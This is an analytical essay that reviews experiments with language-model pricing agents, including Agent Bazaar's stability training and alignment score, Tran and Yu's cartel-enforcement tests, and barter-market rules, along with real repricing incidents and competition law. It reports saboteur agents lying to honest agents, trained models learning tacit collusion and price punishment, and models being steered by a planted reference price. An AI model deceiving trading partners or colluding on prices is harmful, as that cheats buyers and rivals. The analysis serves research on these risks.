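The stability score is (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − volatility), with volatility scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score can't be higher than the share of firms that survive, so a market where 21 per cent survive can't score 0.39. The two starting figures must come from different markets or use different definitions or scales. The improvement is large on both measures, but the two results shouldn't be combined.

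The 0 per cent survival rate for ordinary firms is also hard to interpret. Under the curriculum, a model whose firms survive 21 per cent of the time trains only in markets with five stabilising firms and no ordinary ones. The zero may come from a separate test, or it may mean only that there were no ordinary firms to measure. In that case, the rise to 68 per cent has no measured baseline.

This matters because Karten and colleagues treat the 68 per cent as their key result. They argue that the trained firm gives the market a credible price floor, which saves its rivals too. A simpler explanation is that trained firms may keep ordinary firms in business just by charging more, which leaves them the customers. Suppose buyers compare three prices, and an ordinary firm charges $1.50 and orders 18 items every day. If the other four firms charge $2, it sells all 18 and makes $7 a day. If they also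 charge about $1.50, it sells six on average, loses $11 a day and fails on day 24.

### What a 32-day market can show

The main experiment ran for 365 days, more than 11 times as long as a training episode. If each firm in the training markets also started with $500 and paid the 5 per cent cash tax, surviving a training episode means something different from surviving the main experiment.

Under those rules, a firm that sells nothing and orders nothing still has about $65 after 32 days, so it would score 100 per cent for survival, compared with 87 per cent for the trained model.

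So a firm has to make unusually bad decisions to fail this quickly. It must lose more than $6 a day, or about $30 a day for all five firms, and only $2 of each firm's loss is overhead. If a firm sells six items a day and orders no more than that, it must lose about 67 cents on each by charging about 33 cents for something that costs $1. Without the tax, it would have to lose more than $15 a day, and even giving its goods away would cost it only $8 a day.

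Too much stock is a more plausible cause. A firm that charges $2, the price the trained model settled on, loses $7 a day and fails on day 30 if it sells six items a day and orders 17. Training may therefore have mostly taught Qwen to order sensibly, a useful skill that has little to do with resisting a price war. Daily records of orders and unsold stock would show whether it did.

A short training episode can also end before a slowly failing firm goes bankrupt. In the previous section's example, three stabilising firms that kept their price at $2 against two cheaper rivals went bankrupt on day 64. If the episode ended on day 32, each would still have about $81 and count as a survivor. Training would then not discourage the behaviour that leads to the later bankruptcy.

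### Compared with instructions alone

The fairest comparison is between Qwen before and after training, and training clearly helped this model. If the untrained firms already had the stabilising instructions, as their name suggests, 21 per cent of firms stayed in business with instructions alone and 87 per cent with instructions plus training.

A stronger model may not need training. When all five firms were instructed to hold their price and buyers compared three prices, only one of Gemini's 15 firms failed in a full year. That is a better survival rate than the trained model's, over a much longer period. The instructions failed when only three firms received them, or when buyers compared five prices. Karten and colleagues don't report the trained model's bankruptcy rate separately for either setting, so it can't be compared with Gemini's in the cases that matter most.

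They also report no repeats of the training run. Two runs with different random draws can produce models that behave quite differently, so one successful run is weaker evidence than the 864 markets suggest.

### The Economic Alignment Score

Karten and colleagues do compare the trained model with others, but on a combined measure, the Economic Alignment Score (EAS). It is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

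EAS = ¼ × [(1 − *b*)(1 − *σ*) + *d*(1 − *φ*) + *m* + *p*]

| Part | Formula | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | (1 − *b*)(1 − *σ*) | Bankruptcy rate *b* and scaled volatility *σ* |
| Integrity | *d*(1 − *φ*) | Share of fraudulent sellers detected, *d*, and rate of purchases from them, *φ* |
| Welfare | *m* | Market survival rate |
| Profitability | *p* | Profit, scaled |

They scored 20 models, and the trained Qwen came first. These are the nine scores they give in the text.

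| Model | Parameters | EAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained | 9 billion | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not public | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 9 billion | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4 | Not public | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 0.18 |

Karten and colleagues conclude from these scores that a model's size doesn't predict how well it behaves in a market. The two Hermes models are good evidence for this, because they have the same number of parameters but their scores differ by 0.54. The researchers also make the stronger claim that economic alignment is "orthogonal to general capability". The ranking can't establish that, because size is a poor measure of capability when the models come from different years. A proper test would compare the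 EAS with scores on reasoning or business tasks.

### What the score rewards

The integrity part of the EAS, which makes up a quarter of it, has nothing to do with prices. It comes from The Lemon Market, a separate simulation of used-car sales with 12 buyers and 12 sellers. One fraudster secretly runs several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings ruin the reputation of one of these sellers, the fraudster drops that identity and opens another. A model scores well if it spots the fake sellers and doesn't buy from them.

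That is a worthwhile test, but it can change the order of a ranking that people might read as a measure of price stability. The trained Qwen leads Sonnet by 0.19, less than the 0.25 that integrity alone can contribute. None of Sonnet's firms failed in The Crash when buyers compared three prices. Its lower score could come from other settings or from the used cars, but the published ranking gives only the totals.

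Integrity probably explains little of Qwen's improvement. Training raised its detection rate from 88 to 92 per cent, and its rate of purchases from fraudulent sellers stayed below 13 per cent throughout. On those figures, integrity accounts for only about 0.01 of the total gain of about 0.32, so most of the gain must come from The Crash.

The welfare part is more troubling, because it measures whether the market survives and doesn't count what buyers pay. Suppose five firms all charge $1.50, share 30 customers equally and never fail. Each makes $1 a day. If they all charge $4 instead, each makes $16. Stability and welfare are perfect in both markets, and integrity is unaffected. If $16 is the highest profit in the comparison, profitability rises from 0.06 to 1, and the EAS goes up by 0.23. A durable cartel would therefore score higher than a healthy competitive market, even though its customers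 pay $75 a day more in total.

The score also counts bankruptcy twice, in stability and in welfare, if the survival rate is the share of firms still in business. To better reflect buyers' interests, the welfare part could be replaced with the share of the gains from trade that buyers keep, which Bichler and colleagues measured in their pricing experiments. Agent Bazaar's buyers have no maximum price, so the simulation would first need to include one.

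Another problem is that each part of the score is scaled to the best model in the comparison, so a model's score depends on which others took part. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that new models can shift existing scores and say they intended this. New models can also reverse the ranking of two existing models, as in this invented example.

| | Other three parts, added together | Daily profit | EAS if the best profit is $10 | EAS if a new model makes $20 |
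|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.50 | $10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 1.80 | $5 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Model A loses first place although neither model has changed how it behaves.

The ranking covers what Karten and colleagues call hard markets, those with three or fewer stabilising firms and a discovery limit of at least 1. The limit can't be lower than 1, so the second condition excludes no markets. The average therefore includes markets with a limit of 1, where each buyer sees only one price and undercutting wins no customers.

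Finally, the trained model had already spent 27 iterations in this simulation, and its training signal may have included parts of the score itself. The other models had no such preparation, so it is not surprising that the trained model did well.

### What training rivals teach

A model trained against one kind of rival may have learned something that works only against that rival. Tran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by training small models against different opponents and checking what each had learned.

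Tran and Yu's market is close to the one Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from how a firm's price followed its rival's, but prices can move together without punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern with a model they had told to consider only the current round's profit.

Tran and Yu test how a firm reacts when its rival cuts its price. They copy a running market, including each firm's history and all the random draws to come. In the copy, they make one firm cut its price by 10 per cent for one round, then let both markets continue. Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to $1.63. If the other firm charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy, and still $1.81 in the original, the cut is the only likely cause. The other firm has matched the cut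 in full, which counts as a response of 1. A firm that maximises its current profit responds by 0.29 to 0.44, so only a larger response suggests punishment. They also check whether the cut was profitable for the firm that made it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, against three kinds of rival. One was a copy of the model. Another always matched the model's price from the previous round. The third charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time, unless the model responded with a price war. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced the 10 per cent price cut.

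| Trained against | Price when paired with itself | Response to the cut | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | $1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies its last price | $2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | $2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The gain covers nine rounds and is measured in units of one round's competitive profit. The figures come from the first training run with each rival.

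The model that trained against itself learned to add 50 cents to its cost and ignore its rival. At the original scale, this put its price close to the competitive price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the competitive markup rose to $4.73, but the model still added 50 cents, and its profit fell to 11 per cent of the competitive level.

Against the copying rival, the model learned to keep its price high because the rival matched any cut one round later. But it never learned to punish a cut, because this rival never cut first. When two models trained this way competed, either could have profited by undercutting the other.

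The model that had faced a cheater learned to match its rival's last price. Two of these models also charged $2.00 and earned almost exactly the same profit as the previous pair, but a seller that cut its price by 10 per cent now lost money. Someone looking only at prices and profits would not notice this difference.

Matching price cuts was not a reliable defence. In nine training runs against the cheater, it made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four. In two others, the models undercut each other until their prices fell to cost or below. Small cuts were often profitable even when the rival matched them.

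### A trained stabilising firm among strangers

The trained firm in Agent Bazaar also ended up charging about $2.00, twice its cost. It could be following a fixed rule, matching its rivals' prices, or charging a round number that the model tends to produce. Each of these strategies would perform differently against rivals that weren't in its training.

A firm with a fixed price would be as easy to undercut as one that follows the stabilising instructions. A change in costs could be just as dangerous, because every market that Karten and colleagues describe had a unit cost of $1. If the cost rose to $2.50 and the firm kept charging $2.00, it would lose 50 cents on every sale.

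With a matching rule, the trained model would keep its customers but might follow a determined undercutter below cost. The frozen copy of Qwen gave it limited practice against one, because markets at the third stage had fewer than one ordinary firm on average. Karten and colleagues say nobody has tested the model in markets where rivals keep adapting.

A number in the prompt could also steer a trained model. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Sixteen of them opened at exactly that price in at least 97 per cent of sessions, though none had done so before the line was added, and 12 of the 19 then mostly stayed there. A model with the same tendency could copy the market average from its morning report, and so lower its price one day behind the market in a price war.

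The evidence from Tran and Yu only partly applies here. Their trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their markets had two firms that couldn't go bankrupt. Qwen 3.5 9B may have learned something more general. It would help to run Tran and Yu's test on a copy of an Agent Bazaar market with several trained firms, forcing one to charge $1.80 for a day to see whether the others stay at $2.00. Repeating the test over 365 days with lasting price cuts, a different unit cost, and rivals run by Gemini or Sonnet would show much more than the current survival rates do.

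Karten and colleagues suggest self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, as a next step. The first row of the table above suggests that this may not work well, because a model whose copies don't undercut one another has no reason to learn how to respond to undercutting.

### When instructions teach what training misses

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally. Against the cheating rival, a price war would have earned the model about 5 per cent more than matching, because it would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. But in each run, the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Larger models may not be more likely to try one, since untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters chose a price war in at most 1.5 per cent of their responses.

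An instruction avoids this problem. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, without training it, to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. It did so, and a seller that undercut it lost money. The punishment was milder than the price war and the model was bigger, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that instructions could introduce a useful but unfamiliar response and training could make it reliable.

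Tran and Yu tried something similar, replacing one in ten responses to cheating with a price war and training on the result. All four models learned to start price wars, but three did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. When the researchers forced only three responses in a hundred, one of the two resulting models couldn't trade with a copy of itself without crashing the price. Starting from $2.00, the two firms undercut each other faster and faster until the price reached cost or below in all 40 test sessions, and it fell to zero in 38 of them.

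## What could limit a price collapse in a real marketplace?

Nothing in Tran and Yu's test markets could stop two trained models from cutting their price to zero. In a real marketplace, a seller can set a minimum price, and the company that runs the marketplace can take down a listing or cancel an order. Pricing programs have undercut one another online for more than a decade, and in the best-documented cases the price fall either ended within hours or was followed by higher prices.

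### The penny prices of December 2014

On the evening of 12 December 2014, thousands of items on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as one penny. Their sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), customers paid the video game seller Go2Games £146.59 for goods worth £10,990.78, which it shipped. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* quotes another seller, who lost £100,000 of stock in two hours and expected to be bankrupt in January.

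This was probably not a price war. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a "self-reinforcing loop", which would make it like the fly book case, but with prices falling instead of rising. But Channel 4 News reported three days after the fault that the cause was still unclear. The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* describes only a problem that sent incorrect prices to Amazon, which could happen without any seller reacting to a rival's price. The program was also meant never to go below the minimum price a seller had entered, but according to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, that safeguard failed.

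RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour. It still had the prices that sellers had originally loaded, so it could restore them over the next several hours. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but not those that had already shipped. Sellers who kept their goods in Amazon's warehouses lost the most because they couldn't stop the parcels from going out.

A price war would be harder to undo than the software fault. If five firms cut their prices from $2 to $1.20 over a month, nobody has made an obvious mistake, so there is no correct price to restore and no reason to cancel the sales. The fault is still a warning, because one company's software set prices for many sellers and a single error reached them all on the same evening. An error in a language model could likewise affect all the firms that use it.

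### Undercutting on Amazon and at petrol stations

Ordinary undercutting on Amazon has lowered prices without driving them down to cost. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) found that sellers who started using repricing software cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. The software companies then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to follow.

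The result resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Maskin and Tirole's model, except that a program set to stay a cent below its rival automatically follows when the rival raises its price. The seller that resets its price upward therefore doesn't need an agreement, though it couldn't count on a language model to follow.

Musolff found that resetting eventually raised the market price by 11.4 per cent in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. A fall of 9.67 per cent followed by a rise of 11.4 per cent would leave the price less than 1 per cent above where it started, although the two estimates come from different sets of markets. Resetting was fairly rare in the data, so it can't be protecting most Amazon sellers.

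A firm that raises its price alone loses more in Agent Bazaar than it would in a real marketplace like Amazon, because it loses a whole day's sales before anyone can respond. By 2018, the price of the average product on Amazon was reportedly changing every ten minutes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

German petrol stations had no price war when many of them adopted pricing software from a company called a2i Systems. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu compared stations before and after adoption and found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, a result quoted in Harrington (2024). In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Accounts of the size of the increase differ. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* gives 28 per cent where both stations in a two-station market adopted, and *Learning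 Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives 38 per cent for fuel retailers.

If the software had raised margins through better forecasts of demand, isolated stations should have gained too, so it probably raised them by weakening competition. Each station had few rivals to watch, and petrol prices often change several times a day, so a station that cut its price could expect its rivals to match it within hours, before it had won many customers.

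### Do language models already set prices unsupervised?

Most of this evidence comes from programs that follow fixed rules. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) write in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that such programs are still far more common in online retail than complex AI tools, but they cite a 2023 study, which is too old to cover the latest language models.

Some software companies now publish designs for AI agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and prices. In the designs that Bichler and colleagues cite, the agent prepares a price change and an operator approves it. Shops may not use the agents this way, and an owner with thousands of items may approve every change without looking. Still, the designs suggest that The Crash, where a model's price takes effect at once, describes what sellers could do with language models rather than how most sellers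 work today.

Cost is another restraint. Bichler and colleagues point out that asking a language model for every price is expensive, particularly for cheap goods. A shop that earns a few cents on each sale has good reason to use the model only occasionally and leave daily price changes to a simple rule.

### A seller's own minimum price

The most common safeguard is a minimum price that the seller enters for each product. Manny_Amazon, who answers questions for Amazon on its seller forum, gives the formula as item cost plus Amazon's fees plus the minimum profit the seller wants. The formula leaves out rent and other overheads, so the profit has to cover them. In Agent Bazaar, a firm with six customers a day could still go bankrupt if its minimum price were below 33 cents.

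The 2014 fault showed that one error can disable both the pricing program and the price limit kept inside it. Before the fault, Amazon had announced a second check, which started on 14 January 2015. RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors* explains that sellers can store a minimum and maximum price with Amazon. If a program submits a price outside those limits, Amazon takes down the listing. Sellers who enter no limits get default ones, which Amazon bases on past prices and doesn't publish.

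A default based on past prices would catch a sudden drop to a penny. It might miss a price war, because if a price falls by 2 per cent a day, the recent prices used to set the default fall too.

Some sellers may switch the second check off. Aura, another repricing company, advises against storing price limits with Amazon because they may conflict with the limits in its own program. For example, if Amazon's minimum is higher than Aura's, Amazon may take the listing down. This is inconvenient if the seller forgot to update a number, but the check is meant to stop sales at prices that are too low.

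A minimum price keeps a seller from losing money on each sale, but like the stabilising firm's price floor, it doesn't bring in customers while rivals charge less.

### One floor for every seller

If a price floor applies to the whole marketplace, no rival can undercut a firm that charges the minimum. Suppose no firm in Agent Bazaar can charge less than $1.40 and buyers who see equal prices split evenly. Once all five firms charge $1.40, each sells six items a day and makes 40 cents after overhead, whether buyers compare one price, three or five.

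Separate promises to stay at or above $1.40 don't have this effect, as the following cases show for buyers who compare all five prices.

| Arrangement | Prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced floor, all firms at it | Five at $1.40 | Each makes $0.40 a day |
| Five promises with different target prices | $1.40, $1.50, $1.60, $1.70, $1.80 | One makes $10.00 a day and four fail on day 51 |
| Four promises and one firm that makes none | Four at $1.40, one at $1.39 | One makes $9.70 a day and four fail on day 51 |

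In the second case, every firm has kept its promise. Under an enforced floor, the four higher-priced firms could cut their prices to $1.40 without the risk of being undercut.

This is an inference from the market's rules, not an experimental result. Karten and colleagues varied how many firms were told to hold their price, but they didn't enforce a price floor on any firm. Two other experiments did have floors. Bichler and colleagues allowed no price below unit cost, so a sale at the floor leaves nothing for overhead. Hillenbrand and colleagues used a minimum price of 2 and a cost of zero, so two sellers at the floor both make money. Neither experiment included overhead or bankruptcy, so price floors appear to be untested on firms that can fail.

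The floor also leaves firms little room for error. If a firm starts with $500 and makes 40 cents a day, the 5 per cent cash tax shrinks its cash towards $8, and nine unsold items would then bankrupt it. Without the tax, it would end the year with about $646.

Setting the right floor for a real market would be much harder. At a floor of $1.40, thirty customers can support six firms. A profitable floor tends to attract a seventh, and each firm would then lose about 29 cents a day. Sellers also have different costs. At $1.40, a seller that pays $1.20 for the same item would lose 80 cents a day, while one that pays 70 cents couldn't pass its saving on to buyers. Buyers would also pay 5 per cent more than the price at which five firms break even.

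### Enforced rules and voluntary ones

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares enforced and voluntary rules in a barter market. Eighteen agents, all run by the model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and could benefit only from consuming the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back.

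The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. They added saboteurs that always cheated, starting with four after round 50 and ending with 16 among 34 agents. The score is the total benefit to the average honest agent.

| Rule added to free communication | How it works | Score | Compared with no added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides hand it over | 1,556 | +29% |
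| Network rewiring | Agents drop partners who cheat | 1,352 | +12% |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 | +7% |
| None | Agents can only talk | 1,209 | |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and a cheat pays a penalty | 1,130 | −7% |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's record | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to bring a case | 852 | −30% |
| Private sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

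Mediation worked best because neither side could cheat once both had agreed to use it, and honest agents lost nothing by using it. Contracts were also meant to be enforced, but agents had to propose, review and sign each one. They completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Of the contracts that came due, 21 per cent were breached despite the penalty.

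Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs run by the same model, and rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times. Under the most damaging version, the saboteurs flooded honest agents with bait offers and lied about the motives behind real trades, telling an agent that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The score fell by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but trade continued. The researchers conclude that sabotage can weaken mediation but not destroy it.

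With one run per condition, that figure is uncertain. The first version of the attack raised the score by 14 per cent, a change as large as the drop under the most damaging version. The researchers also attacked only the mediated market, so the experiment can't show whether the others would have held up worse. Even when nearly half the agents were saboteurs and no rule had been added, honest agents' benefit was only 11 per cent lower in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50. This market was in much less danger of collapse than the ones in The Crash.

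Mediation has no direct equivalent in a price war. A neutral program can make sure that both sides deliver what they promised, but a firm that charges $1.39 breaks no promise to its customers. The closest match is an enforced price floor, which, like mediation, removes an option instead of punishing firms for using it. Private sanctions had poor results, which suggests that sellers may not pay to punish an undercutter, even if all of them would benefit.

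### Limits on how often prices change

A marketplace could also let sellers change each price only once a day or once a week. This would slow any feedback loop, including one that nobody has noticed. In Agent Bazaar, the price war of daily 2 per cent cuts ruins all five firms on day 52. With weekly cuts, this would take until about day 165, so the owners would have more than three extra months to step in.

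However, the limit doesn't change where the price is heading, and it makes each cut more profitable. When five firms charge $1.50 and buyers compare three prices, a firm that drops to $1.49 makes an extra $5.82 a day. It gains only that $5.82 if its rivals can respond the next morning, but $40.74 if they have to wait a week. The German petrol stations may have kept their margins up partly because they could match a cut within hours.

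A better rule might limit cuts and leave increases free, so that prices could recover faster than they fell. The studies of Amazon sellers and petrol stations compare sellers with and without pricing software, so they provide no direct evidence on such a limit. The order freeze that worked in the simulated share market is only a loose guide, because a goods market has no value traders to buy while the others wait.

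### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each price would have stopped the penny sales and the $23 million book listing, because anyone can recognise errors like these. But there may be too many prices to check. According to The Irish Times, RepricerExpress could reprice 60,000 listings an hour. At ten seconds each, one person could check 360 an hour, so keeping up would take 167 people.

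A shop could require approval for any price below 90 per cent of its level a month earlier. In a price war of daily 2 per cent cuts, the sixth cut would then need approval. If the shop required approval only for single changes of more than, say, 5 per cent, none of these cuts would need it.

Requiring a person to approve price cuts doesn't by itself give that person better options than the model had. An owner who refuses a cut may sell nothing that day. Human approval is therefore a much better defence against a faulty program than against a price war in which every cut makes sense for the firm making it.

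What sellers see on the screen can change how they choose to set prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues had participants build pricing programs on a dashboard like the ones sellers use, then ran the programs in pairs for 50 rounds. In each round, the program with the lower price made the sale. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask a language model for advice, and others could choose ready-made strategies.

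Most of these additions raised prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a strategy that copies the rival's last price, and advice from a language model didn't raise them further. Participants mainly set higher starting prices and chose programs that undercut less. When language models built the programs instead, reasoning models ended with higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning chose undercutting more often and ended with low prices.

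A dashboard warning is easy to add and might prevent a price war. But the participants' markets had no bankruptcies to prevent, so buyers paid higher prices and got no benefit in return. The companies that write the warnings may not mind, since Hillenbrand and colleagues note that a marketplace that takes a commission earns more when prices are higher, and that a software company keeps its subscribers if they are profitable.

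### When a safeguard becomes price fixing

Competition law offers sellers little protection from a price war, because selling below cost is usually lawful. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group* requires a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing to show that the price was below the seller's cost and that the seller could expect to recover its losses later by charging more. The main EU rule covers only dominant firms. Under the Court of Justice's 1991 judgment in *AKZO*, a dominant firm breaks the law if it charges less than its average variable cost, which is the average per item of the costs that rise with output. A price above that but below average total cost is unlawful if part of a plan to drive out a competitor. Some countries go further. France, for example, generally bans shops from reselling goods at a loss.

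These rules would probably not prevent a crash like the ones in Agent Bazaar. Its five firms start out equal, so none is dominant. A firm that serves every customer at $1.10 can also ruin its four rivals even though its price stays above both its variable cost and its average total cost.

Measures that keep prices up carry more legal risk. Sellers that each decide to hold their prices, without any agreement, generally break no law in the United States or the EU. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* notes that such tacit collusion often falls outside competition law. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) cites a 2018 view that US law doesn't forbid collusion between programs that choose their pricing rules without human intervention. That view predates language models that propose price floors to each other by email, as the vending-machine sellers did.

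An agreement between competitors on a minimum price is price fixing in both places, even if the price is modest and the sellers would otherwise fail. This is also true if they use software to carry it out. In *United States v. Topkins*, which Fisher (2025) describes, a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with his competitors by writing computer code. Five owners who agreed to put the same $1.40 floor in their models' instructions would risk the same charge.

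If the marketplace imposed the floor, sellers might still be liable under competition law, even though the marketplace isn't one of the competitors. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a restriction very close to a price floor. An online booking system had capped travel agents' discounts at 3 per cent and told them so in a message. The court held that agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a common scheme unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

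Shared pricing software raises the same question, and two US states have recently tightened their rules on it. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The ban covers tools that use competitors' data and are shared by two or more sellers, and the law also forbids pressuring a seller to accept the tool's price. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. Two shops don't break California's law just by using the same language model, but a supplier that used one shop's data to set another's prices would be much more likely to break it.

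Several of the safeguards can also look like collusion. The Sling, which publishes commentary on competition policy, says repricing programs can collude tacitly by setting similar floor prices, reacting more slowly, and matching prices without undercutting them, among other ways. A regulator who finds competing programs doing all of this can't easily tell whether the sellers are avoiding ruin, overcharging, or both.

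The legally safest price floor is one that each seller sets alone, based on its own costs. But five sellers with different costs will have different floors, and the seller with the lowest floor can still take all the customers.
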